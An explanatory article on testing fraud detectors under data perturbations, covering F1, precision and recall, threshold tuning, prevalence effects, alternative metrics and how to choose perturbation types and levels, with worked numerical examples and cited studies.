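# Measuring the robustness of fraud detectors with F1 scores across perturbation types, levels and random seeds

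## What is measured when a fraud detector is tested under perturbation?

A fraud detector consists of a model that scores how likely each transaction, account or insurance claim is to be fraudulent, and a threshold that determines whether to flag the case. Developers usually test a detector on past cases that were left out of training and whose true labels are known. Later cases may have an empty merchant field, a wrong amount or a missing link between two accounts, or a fraudster may have altered a payment to look ordinary. A perturbation test imitates these problems by changing the data by a known amount and measuring how far the detector's performance falls below its performance on the unchanged data. Performance is often measured by the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of frauds the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

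### From transaction to flag

In card payments, such a model is one of five layers of control described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook. The payment terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the available balance, and simple if-then rules then block payments that match a known bad pattern. Both steps take milliseconds. Payments that pass go on to hand-written scoring rules and to a data-driven model, which has learned from past transactions with known labels. The model uses the payment itself and added context, such as the cardholder's average spending or the place of the previous purchase. Finally, human investigators look at the alerts, phone cardholders and record whether each alert was fraud. They can check only a few alerts a day, so a false alarm takes time they could have spent on a real one. In a perturbation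 test, "the detector" means the data-driven model with its threshold.

The model gives each transaction *x* a score *p(x)* between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. The detector flags *x* if *p(x)* is greater than a threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.5, it flags a transaction that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41. With *t* at 0.4, it flags both.

Nearly all the payments a fraud detector checks are genuine. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024. The share was smaller by number of payments, between 0.014% and 0.016% in each half-year from 2022 to 2024, or roughly one payment in 6,000 to 7,000.

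Public research data sets have a higher prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are fraud, than that. The best-known one, from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), covers two days of European card transactions in September 2013, and 492 of its 284,807 payments (0.17%) are fraud. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, gives a prevalence of 3.5% for IEEE-CIS, a set of 590,540 online transactions.

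### Counting hits and errors

Take 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are fraud, and a detector that flags 120 of them. Of those 120 flags, 80 are right and 40 are false alarms. The remaining 20 frauds slip through. Every transaction falls into one of four boxes, and the table of these boxes is the confusion matrix:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud (100)** | True positives, TP = 80 | False negatives, FN = 20 |
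| **Genuine (9,900)** | False positives, FP = 40 | True negatives, TN = 9,860 |

When fraud is rare, accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, barely distinguishes a useful detector from a useless one. The detector above catches 80 of the 100 frauds and has an accuracy of (80 + 9,860) / 10,000 = 99.4%. A detector that never flags anything gets all 9,900 genuine transactions right and all 100 frauds wrong, for an accuracy of 99.0%, less than half a percentage point lower. On the European card data, it would reach 99.8%.

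*Threshold-based metrics*, in the Fraud Detection Handbook, shows the same effect with ten transactions, two of them fraudulent. Accuracy is 80% when the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alert, and also 80% when it is low enough to catch both frauds but raises two false alarms. Accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false alarm the same weight, and the many easy genuine cases outweigh both kinds of error in the score.

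Precision and recall leave that pile out. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 = 0.667
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80

Each is easy to push up alone. Flagging all 10,000 transactions gives a recall of 1, with a precision of 0.01. F1 combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs:

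F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Substituting the definitions into the first form gives the second, which is quicker to use. For the running example, F1 is 160 / (160 + 40 + 20) = 0.727. For the detector that flags everything, it is 200 / (200 + 9,900) = 0.020, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be a misleadingly high 0.505. The detector that never flags anything has no true positives, so its F1 is 0.

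F1 is computed with fraud as the positive class and does not count true negatives. It also depends on prevalence and on the threshold, so a score describes a model at a particular threshold. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) handles the threshold dependence by reporting each detector's best F1 over all possible thresholds.

Now suppose that 30% of the entries in the test data go missing, and the detector catches 60 frauds instead of 80, still with 40 false alarms. F1 falls by 0.127, to 120 / (120 + 40 + 40) = 0.600, while accuracy falls only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

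### Perturbations, seeds and runs

In that last example, the *perturbation type*, or kind of change, is missing values, and the *perturbation level*, or amount of change, is 30%. The unit of the level depends on the type. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tests models on tabular data but not for fraud, uses three types. For random noise, the level is a multiple of each feature's standard deviation; for missing values, it is the probability that any given entry is removed; and for shuffling, it is the fraction of features whose values are swapped between records. A noise level of 0.3 is therefore not comparable to a missing-value level of 0.3. Other types change the links in a payment network or let an attacker choose the changes.

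Level zero means unchanged data, and the *baseline* is the F1 at level zero of the same detector, with the same seed and test cases as the perturbed run. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) gives a clear example of such a series of levels, again from outside fraud. It trains the model on clean data, freezes its parameters, and tests it at severity 0 and at five increasing amounts of noise, from 0.1 to 2 standard deviations.

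The *drop* is the baseline F1 minus the perturbed F1, which in the running example is 0.727 − 0.600 = 0.127. Some studies instead report the drop as a percentage of the baseline. Zeng and colleagues, who use a different score from F1, list a fall from 0.433 to 0.075 as a drop of 82.6%. By that convention, the drop in the running example would be about 17%.

A single F1 score is not enough, because training a detector involves chance. The computer randomly splits the transactions into training and test sets, and many models also start from random internal values. A *seed* is a number that fixes these random choices, so the same seed reproduces the result and another gives a slightly different one. Studies differ in which choices the seed fixes, so a report has to state them. A *run* is one complete pass of training and testing under one seed.

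The mean and standard deviation (SD) summarise the F1 scores from several runs. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, *n*. The SD measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean, and is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by *n* − 1 and taking the square root. If the running example scores 0.727, 0.747 and 0.707 under three seeds, the mean is 0.727. The distances from the mean are 0, 0.020 and −0.020, their squares add up to 0.0008, dividing by 2 gives 0.0004, and the square root gives an SD of 0.020. Papers usually write the mean and SD together as 0.727 ± 0.020.

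### The results grid

A full test repeats this for several detectors, perturbation types and levels. The results form a grid in which each combination of detector, type and level is a *cell* containing one F1 score per seed. The invented grid below has two detectors, two types, two levels of each type and three seeds. Detector A is the running example.

| Detector | Perturbation type | Level | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± SD | Mean drop |
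|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (baseline) | 0 | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.707 | 0.727 ± 0.020 | – |
| A | Missing values | 10% | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.690 ± 0.015 | 0.037 |
| A | Missing values | 30% | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.600 ± 0.030 | 0.127 |
| A | Noise | 0.1 SD | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.724 ± 0.020 | 0.003 |
| A | Noise | 0.5 SD | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.690 | 0.705 ± 0.018 | 0.022 |
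| B | None (baseline) | 0 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.700 ± 0.012 | – |
| B | Missing values | 10% | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.685 ± 0.011 | 0.015 |
| B | Missing values | 30% | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.050 |
| B | Noise | 0.1 SD | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.677 | 0.690 ± 0.013 | 0.010 |
| B | Noise | 0.5 SD | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.625 | 0.640 ± 0.015 | 0.060 |

In the third row, where 30% of entries are missing, detector A scored 0.600, 0.630 and 0.570 under the three seeds, a mean of 0.600 with an SD of 0.030. Compared with the baseline for the same seed, its score dropped by 0.727 − 0.600 = 0.127 under the first seed, 0.117 under the second and 0.137 under the third, an average of 0.127.

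The number of F1 scores in a grid grows quickly. This grid already needs 30, made up of six baselines and 24 perturbed results. Both perturbation types share a baseline because zero noise and zero missing values both leave the data unchanged. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a study of attack detection in industrial plants, mixes attack data into the training set and scores the results by F1. With three seeds and four contamination levels, it had 33 clean baselines and 396 contaminated runs, twelve for each baseline.

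Testers use such a grid to see how much a detector's F1 score drops as the perturbation grows, and which of several detectors loses least. To see the drop, they compare levels within one detector's rows. A loses 0.037 with 10% of entries missing and 0.127 with 30%. To rank detectors, they compare them at the same perturbation type and level. With 30% of entries missing, B loses less than A (0.050 against 0.127), but under the stronger noise B loses more (0.060 against 0.022).

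In *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning*, Heidrich, Heidemann and colleagues (2026) filled in a grid of this kind for real fraud detectors, using the Elliptic data set of Bitcoin transactions. They gave ordinary classifiers extra features computed from the payment network. Then they deleted 25% or 50% of the network's links at random, recomputed the features on the remaining network, and trained and tested the classifiers again with the same ten seeds. Their means exclude the highest and lowest of the ten scores.

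One group of features describes which transactions lie close together in the network. Two classifiers that used these features fared very differently:

| Classifier with proximity features | All links | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a sum of many decision trees) | 0.951 ± 0.005 | 0.936 ± 0.005 | 0.928 ± 0.005 |
| Support vector classifier (a boundary between two classes) | 0.872 ± 0.005 | 0.810 ± 0.006 | 0.556 ± 0.084 |

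Removing half the links lowered XGBoost's mean F1 by 0.023 and the support vector classifier's by 0.316. It also raised the SD of the support vector classifier's F1 from 0.005 to 0.084. These differences could not have been predicted from the baselines, which were only 0.079 apart and had the same SD. The loss also depended on the features. When Heidrich and colleagues gave the same support vector classifier features from graph neural networks, which also draw on the attributes of neighbouring transactions, its mean F1 fell by 0.050, from 0.915 with all links to 0.865 with half of them.

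## What does F1 show about a perturbed detector, and what does it hide?

A perturbation can lower F1 by letting more frauds through or by causing more false alarms, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which. In the running example, the detector catches 80 of 100 frauds with 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.727. If fraudsters disguise their payments while genuine payments stay the same, the detector catches only 60 frauds, still with 40 false alarms. If noise affects every record instead, the detector catches 75 frauds, but more genuine payments cross the threshold and false alarms rise to 75. F1 falls to 0.600 in both cases.

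| | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| Disguised frauds | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Noise on every record | 75 | 25 | 75 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.600 |

F1 drops by 0.127 in both cases. The disguise lets 20 more frauds through, while the noise lets through only five more but gives investigators 35 more false alarms to check.

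It is easy to construct more such pairs. Frauds caught plus frauds missed is the total number of frauds, and frauds caught plus false alarms is the total number of flags, so

F1 = 2TP / (frauds + flags)

With 100 frauds, every detector for which FP = (7/3)TP − 100 has an F1 of 0.600. One such detector catches 45 frauds with 5 false alarms, and another catches 90 with 110. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) plots this relationship as recall against the false-positive rate (the share of genuine cases that the detector flags). All detectors with the same F1 lie on one straight line, whose slope depends on prevalence.

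At an F1 of 0.600, seven extra false alarms cancel out three extra frauds caught. That ratio comes from the F1 formula and doesn't reflect what either error costs a bank. *SecureBank* (2025), a study of bank fraud, assumed for its experiments that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, but did not present this as an estimate for real banks. With those weights, the baseline costs 20 × 50 + 40 = 1,040 units, the noise 1,325 and the disguise 2,040. A results grid should therefore show precision and recall beside every F1.

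### Which threshold?

A perturbation can also lower F1 just by shifting the scores relative to the threshold. How much this affects the results depends on how the tester sets the threshold, and studies use at least three methods.

The tester can choose the threshold on clean validation data, which are past cases kept out of the training and test sets, and then keep it fixed for every perturbation level. *SecureBank*, which did not use perturbations, similarly tried every distinct validation score as a threshold, chose the one with the lowest cost and applied it once to the test set. In a perturbation test, a fixed threshold measures how well an installed detector performs when its data get worse and nobody adjusts it.

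Alternatively, the tester can re-tune the threshold at each level, using validation data with the same perturbation. The result shows what an operator could achieve if they knew about the problem and had labelled examples of it. If a fault halves every score, for example, a detector with a frozen threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, because no score can exceed 0.5, and its F1 is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the original decisions and the original F1 of 0.727. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves more generally that if a score ranks cases in the order of their true probability of fraud, some single threshold on it reaches the best possible F1. The gap between the frozen and re-tuned results is the part of the drop caused by a misplaced threshold, and the rest is mostly due to lost information.

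The best threshold moves even when the scores remain calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases scored 0.3, for example, really are fraud. F1 equals 2TP / (frauds + flags). Flagging one more case whose probability of fraud is *s* adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the resulting rule that the best threshold for calibrated scores is half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 0.727 on clean data and noise lowers it to 0.600, the best threshold falls from 0.364 to 0.300.

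This means the common default threshold of 0.5 is too high for any calibrated detector that falls short of a perfect F1. It also means that an unaltered payment with a score of 0.33 passes on clean data but is flagged after the threshold is re-tuned, only because other records have become noisier. Perturbed scores are often no longer calibrated, so the rule is better for explaining the direction of the change than for predicting the exact threshold.

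Threshold tuning can change F1 substantially. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) used an artificial, highly imbalanced data set on which the best achievable F1 was 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier reached 58.0%. Tuning alone brought two classifiers up to the optimum. The difference of 0.095 is three quarters of the drop in the running example, so F1 scores from studies with different threshold rules are hardly comparable.

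The most generous rule picks whichever threshold gives the highest F1 on the test set itself, as *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* does. This requires the test labels, which an operator does not have when the payments arrive. With few frauds, the resulting F1 also depends heavily on luck. One of the benchmark's graphs, a single time step of the Elliptic Bitcoin data, has 11 frauds among 6,621 transactions. Suppose a threshold chosen on validation data flags 12 transactions, six of them frauds, for an F1 of 12 / (11 + 12) = 0.522. If the next two transactions below the threshold happen to be frauds, lowering it to include them raises F1 to 16 / (11 + 14) = 0.640.

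Two lucky cases thus add 0.118 to F1. A tester who repeats the search at every perturbation level also corrects for any shift in the scores, so the measured drop tends to be smaller than the one an operator would see. This probably does little harm to the benchmark's own purpose, which is to compare ways of publishing detector results without leaking private data, but it makes the detector look more robust than it is.

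Re-tuning helps only if the validation data contain the same change as the test data. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a model on network traffic from Monday to Thursday, froze it, and replayed 703,000 connections from Friday, when most attacks were of different kinds. With the threshold at 0.5 and their fullest set of features, recall was 0.08. The model still ranked attacks fairly well, with a ROC-AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal connection) of 0.86. A second threshold, derived from the training scores, caught no more attacks, because most of Friday's attacks scored below it too.

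### The effect of prevalence

F1 changes with the share of fraud in the test set, even if the detector treats fraudulent and genuine cases exactly as before. Call the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the prevalence *p*. Among *N* cases there are *pN* frauds. The detector catches *rpN* of them and raises *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false alarms. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 and dividing top and bottom by *pN* gives

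F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − p)/p)

The last term is the number of false alarms per fraud in the data. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula. In the running example, *r* is 0.80 and *f* is 40 / 9,900, or 0.404%. In the table, each of the three situations keeps its recall and false-positive rate, and only the prevalence changes. The prevalence in the first row is close to the real share of fraud among card payments.

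| Prevalence | Baseline false alarms per fraud | Baseline F1 | F1, disguised frauds | F1, noise on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 26.9 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.274 | 0.213 | 0.161 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.871 | 0.733 | 0.825 |

The same detector has an F1 of 0.27 on a test set with 0.1% fraud and 0.87 on one with 10%. An F1 from a test set that researchers resampled by removing legitimate cases is therefore not comparable with one from data with the natural proportion of fraud.

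The fraud rate can also change which perturbation lowers F1 more. At 10% fraud, the disguise lowers F1 by 0.138 and the noise by 0.046. At 0.1%, the noise lowers it by 0.113 and the disguise by 0.061, because false alarms now far outnumber frauds. A tester who rebalances the data may therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which perturbation is more damaging.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that the same reversal can occur between two classifiers, which can swap ranks in F1 when only the prevalence changes. They point out that a researcher could exploit this by picking a prevalence at which a favoured method wins.

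One common remedy is to resample the test set until its prevalence matches the real one. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it discards data. Lowering the prevalence in the running example to 0.1% would mean discarding 90 of the 100 frauds, and each remaining fraud would change recall by 0.1. Raising it to 10% would leave 900 genuine payments and, on average, fewer than four false alarms from which to estimate the false-positive rate. It is better to measure recall and the false-positive rate on all the available cases, then use them to calculate F1 at any prevalence. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 against prevalence instead of giving a single value.

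Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, reach the same result by reweighting the false alarms. The authors work at the payments company Worldline, where the share of fraud changes over time, and they wanted to know whether a falling score meant a worse detector or merely fewer frauds. To convert a result from prevalence π to a reference prevalence π₀, they multiply the false positives by

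π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

When the fraud rate falls from 1% to 0.1% in the running example, the factor is 10.09, so the 40 false alarms count as 404, and F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 404) = 0.274, as in the table. On the European card data, applying this correction to a related score, the area under the precision-recall curve, gave a value close to the average over many random subsamples. The correction assumes that only the mix of cases changes. If the frauds are different in the new setting, recall will change too.

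### Flagging everything or nothing

The detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.020 in the running example. At any prevalence *p*, its recall is 1 and its precision is *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which is 0.002 at 0.1% fraud, 0.182 at 10% and 0.667 at 50%. The detector that flags nothing always has an F1 of 0.

These two values matter because badly perturbed detectors end up near them. Lipton and colleagues prove that when the scores contain no information, the threshold with the highest expected F1 is the one that flags everything. If a detector flags *c* cases at random and the data contain *a* frauds, its expected F1 is 2pc / (a + c), which rises with *c*. If a perturbation destroys all the information in the scores, a detector with a re-tuned threshold therefore gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), while one with a frozen threshold may flag nothing and get 0.

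With 1% fraud, the two outcomes are only 0.02 apart in F1, although one of them sends all 10,000 payments to the investigators. The gap is wider when fraud is more common. The loan data used by Zeng and colleagues have a 20% default rate, so flagging every loan gives an F1 of 0.333. In the private-graph benchmark, 1,657 of the 11,473 reviewers in the Yelp data are fraudulent. No detector there can have a best-threshold F1 below 0.252, because one of the available thresholds flags everyone. The corresponding floor on the Elliptic time step is 0.003. A robustness curve that levels off at 0.25 on the Yelp data may look like resilience when the detector has collapsed, so it helps to draw the floor on the plot.

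A detector can raise its F1 by flagging too many items, even if it doesn't flag all of them. *REALIS* (2026), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated images, compared detectors by an F1 calibrated using the method of Siblini and colleagues. On its hardest split, the detector with the second-highest score, 0.68, wrongly flagged 59% of the real images. Flagging every image in a set that is half real and half generated would score 0.667.

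### Positive-class, macro and weighted F1

All the scores so far treat fraud as the positive class. Software can also compute an F1 for the genuine class, counting correctly passed payments as true positives, and then combine the two scores. Macro F1 is their simple average, while weighted F1 weights the average by class size, so if 1% of payments are fraudulent, the genuine class gets 99% of the weight.

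In the running example, the F1 of the genuine class is 2 × 9,860 / (2 × 9,860 + 20 + 40) = 0.997. The table shows how this affects the combined scores.

| | Fraud F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.727 | 0.862 | 0.994 |
| Disguised frauds | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.992 |
| Noise on every record | 0.600 | 0.797 | 0.991 |
| Detector flags nothing | 0 | 0.497 | 0.985 |

The disguise lowers fraud F1 by 0.127, macro F1 by half as much and weighted F1 by 0.002. A detector that flags nothing still has a weighted F1 of 0.985, which would look like excellent robustness in a table of results.

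Macro F1 still depends on prevalence, although authors sometimes choose it because it gives both classes the same weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that each class's score depends on the class proportions, and that a few errors on the majority class can change macro F1 considerably when positives are rare. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows the same dependence for macro precision.

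Bouke and colleagues provide a measured example, from network intrusion data and not from fraud. They trained a boosted-tree model on clean traffic records and added random noise, measured in standard deviations of each feature, to the test records only. These are the results for CICIDS-2017, a public data set with about four normal connections for every attack:

| Noise level | Weighted F1 | Recall (detection rate) | ROC-AUC |
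|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.521 | 0.811 |
| 0.10 | 0.826 | 0.443 | 0.743 |
| 0.25 | 0.786 | 0.360 | 0.663 |

At the lowest noise level, weighted F1 fell by 0.110, while the detection rate fell from nearly all attacks to about half. The published rates imply that F1 for the attack class fell from about 0.91 to about 0.60, almost three times the drop in the weighted score. The model used only twelve features, most of them entropy measures calculated from traffic statistics, and Bouke and colleagues attribute the loss to its reliance on fine differences in value. Other detectors may tolerate the same noise much better, but the gap between the columns results from the weighting and would be even wider if attacks were as rare as card fraud.

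Another of their experiments has close to that prevalence. They left two families of attack out of the training data, then tested on 159 attacks from those families among 182,177 normal connections. Their boosted-tree model with conventional features missed every attack but still had a weighted F1 of 0.998.

The label "F1" alone is therefore ambiguous. Readers who see a value above 0.99 on data with less than 1% fraud should check which version it is.

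### PR-AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

PR-AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. The tester lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plots precision against recall at each step, and takes the area under the curve. The fault that halved every score would leave PR-AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. PR-AUC is therefore useful to report alongside F1 at a frozen threshold. If F1 falls and PR-AUC does not, the threshold is probably in the wrong place. If both fall, the detector has lost some of its ability to tell fraud from genuine payments.

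Zeng and colleagues make PR-AUC their main score because accuracy is unreliable when fraud is rare. But PR-AUC depends on prevalence for the same reason F1 does, and Brabec and colleagues show that it too can reverse the order of two classifiers. Its floor also varies, because a random ranking has a PR-AUC of about *p*. On Zeng and colleagues' loan data, an attack lowered a neural network's PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105, which they list as a 65.9% drop. Since 20% of the loans defaulted, a random ranking would score about 0.20, so the attack left the model ranking loans worse than chance.

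PR-AUC's immunity to score shifts is a weakness as well as a strength. A deployed detector uses a fixed threshold, so if all its scores halve overnight, it can stop catching fraud even though its PR-AUC hasn't changed.

Some researchers go further and prefer ROC-AUC, which does not depend on prevalence. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) tested detectors of dishonest members in a network of Bitcoin traders. At the default threshold, a simple average of ratings had a higher F1 than the paper's own method (0.400 against 0.309), but its ROC-AUC was far lower (0.558 against 0.749). The paper attributes the higher F1 to the wider spread of the simple average's scores, which happened to suit the threshold, and argues that ranking quality matters most in a system that ranks members for a human to review.

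That explanation works for the default threshold but less well for a second comparison in the same study. In that comparison, each method used its own best threshold, which removes any advantage from the spread of the scores, and another rival still came out ahead (0.524 against 0.496).

A standard objection to ROC-AUC, made by Siblini and colleagues, is that it gives false alarms too little importance when fraud is rare, because it measures them as a share of the huge genuine class. Much of the area can come from thresholds with so many false alarms that no operator would use them. In *REALIS*, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images at the default threshold.

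Recall at a fixed false-positive rate falls between these scores and F1. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of genuine cases, then reports the share of frauds it catches. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), on detecting malicious instructions to language models, reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real requests are harmless and even a modest rate of false alarms can make a safeguard unusable. The measure does not depend on prevalence, and it separates the two failures that F1 merged at the start. With noise on every record, the tester would have to raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down from 75 to 40, and recall would probably fall below 0.75.

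Setting the threshold requires only genuine cases, which are plentiful. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a detector of manipulated images. The procedure sorts the scores of *n* harmless cases from low to high and, for a target false-alarm rate α, takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 genuine payments and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. The target holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Noise on genuine records breaks that condition, so here too the tester has to state whether the threshold comes from clean or perturbed data.

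Recall can also mislead when it is reported without the false-positive rate. On CICIDS-2018, another of Bouke and colleagues' data sets, the detection rate rose from 0.234 to 0.312 as the noise increased from 0.05 to 0.25. The ROC-AUC stayed close to 0.5 throughout, so the model was flagging more connections but separating attacks from normal traffic little better than chance.

The main difficulty is choosing the false-positive rate. At the real prevalence of card fraud, a rate of 1% means about 67 false alarms for every fraud in the data, caught or not. Fraud teams with limited time for alerts need far lower rates, which are hard to measure. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false alarms among the 9,900 genuine payments, so the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 32%. Brabec and colleagues prove that the error in precision, at any prevalence,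 is no larger than the greater of the relative errors in recall and in the false-positive rate. A test at such low rates therefore needs many more genuine payments than the running example has.

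## How should perturbation types and levels be chosen?

A tester has to choose perturbation types that imitate real faults in live data and, for each type, a unit and a series of levels. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) is a useful checklist for ordinary database tables. It groups errors into missing, incorrect and redundant data, and includes some that are easy to overlook. One example is disguised missing values, where a system fills an empty field with a plausible value such as 0. The catalog does not cover networks of accounts, which fraud detectors often use.

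The main types that do not involve an adapting attacker are:

| Type | What the tester does | Unit of level | Live problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | Adds a random amount to each number | Multiples of the feature's SD | Rounded, estimated or badly measured values |
| Missing values | Blanks out entries | Share of entries | Empty merchant field, failed data feed |
| Wrong categories | Swaps one category for another | Share of entries changed | Miscoded merchant or card type |
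| Shifted times or amounts | Moves all values the same way | Minutes or hours, or per cent | Wrong time zone, currency error |
| Removed links | Deletes connections in the network | Share of links | Transfers the bank cannot see |
| Undetected fraud | Relabels training frauds as genuine | Share of frauds | Frauds that nobody reported or confirmed |

Altered records should normally stay feasible, with values in range and valid categories, as Zeng and colleagues require for attacks. But a broken data feed can deliver a record that no fraudster could submit.

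### Noise and wrong categories

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, present a framework from the model-risk group of the bank Wells Fargo. They change feature *j* of a record by

change = b × σⱼ × εⱼ

where *b* is the level, which they call the budget, σⱼ is the feature's SD, and εⱼ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. For a feature with an SD of 1 and a level of 2%, 99.7% of the changes are smaller than 0.06.

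Noise can be drawn independently for each feature, or it can follow the correlations in the data, so that two features that usually rise together also get similar errors. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, correlated noise changed the predictions more than independent noise of the same size, because independent errors in similar features partly cancel out. A noise level is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states which method they used.

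Scaling noise by a single SD also works badly for some features. If payments have an SD of £250, a level of 0.1 typically moves a £5 coffee payment by about £25, sometimes below zero. Prakash R and colleagues offer an adaptive version that adds less noise where values lie close together, and they move values outside the observed range back to its nearest edge.

Noise can be too small to change whole-number features. Suppose a count of recent payments has an SD of 3. At a level of 0.05, the noise has an SD of 0.15, and rounding removes every change smaller than 0.5, so only about one entry in 1,200 changes. A detector that relies on counts would look robust because its inputs had hardly changed. The Wells Fargo group enlarges the noise for such features.

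Categories have no natural distance between them. The simplest way to perturb them is to redraw each entry from the feature's overall distribution, but many entries then keep their old value. If 80% of cards are debit cards and 20% are credit cards, redrawing every entry leaves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them unchanged. *QuAIL* (2026), a study of training on corrupted tables, avoids this by choosing each new value only from the other categories.

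Prakash R and colleagues instead define the distance between two categories as the difference in their average outcome, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. Suppose the fraud rate is 2% at supermarkets, 3% at pharmacies and 9% at electronics shops. The distance from supermarket to pharmacy is then 1/7 = 0.14, and the distance from supermarket to electronics shop is 1. At a level of 0.2, a supermarket can become a pharmacy but not an electronics shop. The method also allows only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. The weakness of this distance is that two kinds of shop can have the same fraud rate but little else in common.

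The framework measures how far predictions move, without using labels. It makes *K* altered copies of each record, takes the root mean square of the changes in prediction, and averages the result over all records. If a payment scores 0.40 and its four altered copies score 0.42, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.36, the root mean square change is 0.032. A score that moves from 0.10 to 0.14 raises this measure but leaves F1 at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, so the measure can complement F1 but not replace it.

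Models may rank differently in stability under different perturbation types. On the Taiwanese data, a generalised linear model was the most stable of three models under numerical noise. When only categories changed, XGBoost was the most stable and a neural network, which relied on the categories most, was the least stable.

Prakash R and colleagues recommend keeping levels low, because a good model should respond when an important input really changes. That argument is weaker for data faults, such as a payment recorded under the wrong merchant. The payment itself hasn't changed, so any loss of F1 is a real problem even when the fault is large.

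### Missing values

Most tests blank entries completely at random, but real gaps often depend on the value. *QuAIL* removes extreme numbers more often, with probability

P(missing) = min(0.5, p × |x − median| / (2 × IQR))

where *p* is the nominal level and IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For a normally distributed feature and a *p* of 10%, a value three SDs from the median disappears 11% of the time and a value at the median never does. The average is only 3%.

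If a tester compared this value-dependent blanking with random blanking at 10%, the first would remove 3% of entries and the second 10%. It is better to report the share of entries that actually disappeared. If frauds tend to have unusual amounts, value-dependent blanking also removes more information about frauds than about genuine payments, an effect that random blanking cannot reproduce.

### Undetected fraud

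Label-noise studies often flip labels in both directions. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), for example, applied 20% symmetric noise to a credit fraud data set. When fraud is rare, symmetric noise produces training data unlike what a bank would hold. In a data set of 10,000 payments with 100 frauds, flipping 20% of all labels marks 1,980 genuine payments as fraud, so only 80 of the 2,060 payments labelled as fraud (3.9%) really are. Relabelling only 20% of the frauds as genuine leaves 80 correct fraud labels and 20 frauds among the genuine payments, which is closer to what happens when investigators miss cases.

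*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) models this one-sided error in audits of Greek energy firms. It measures the error by η, the share of frauds that never enter the records. A firm with a true fraud probability of *p(x)* is recorded as a fraud with probability (1 − η)*p(x)*. If η is the same for all firms, every probability shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

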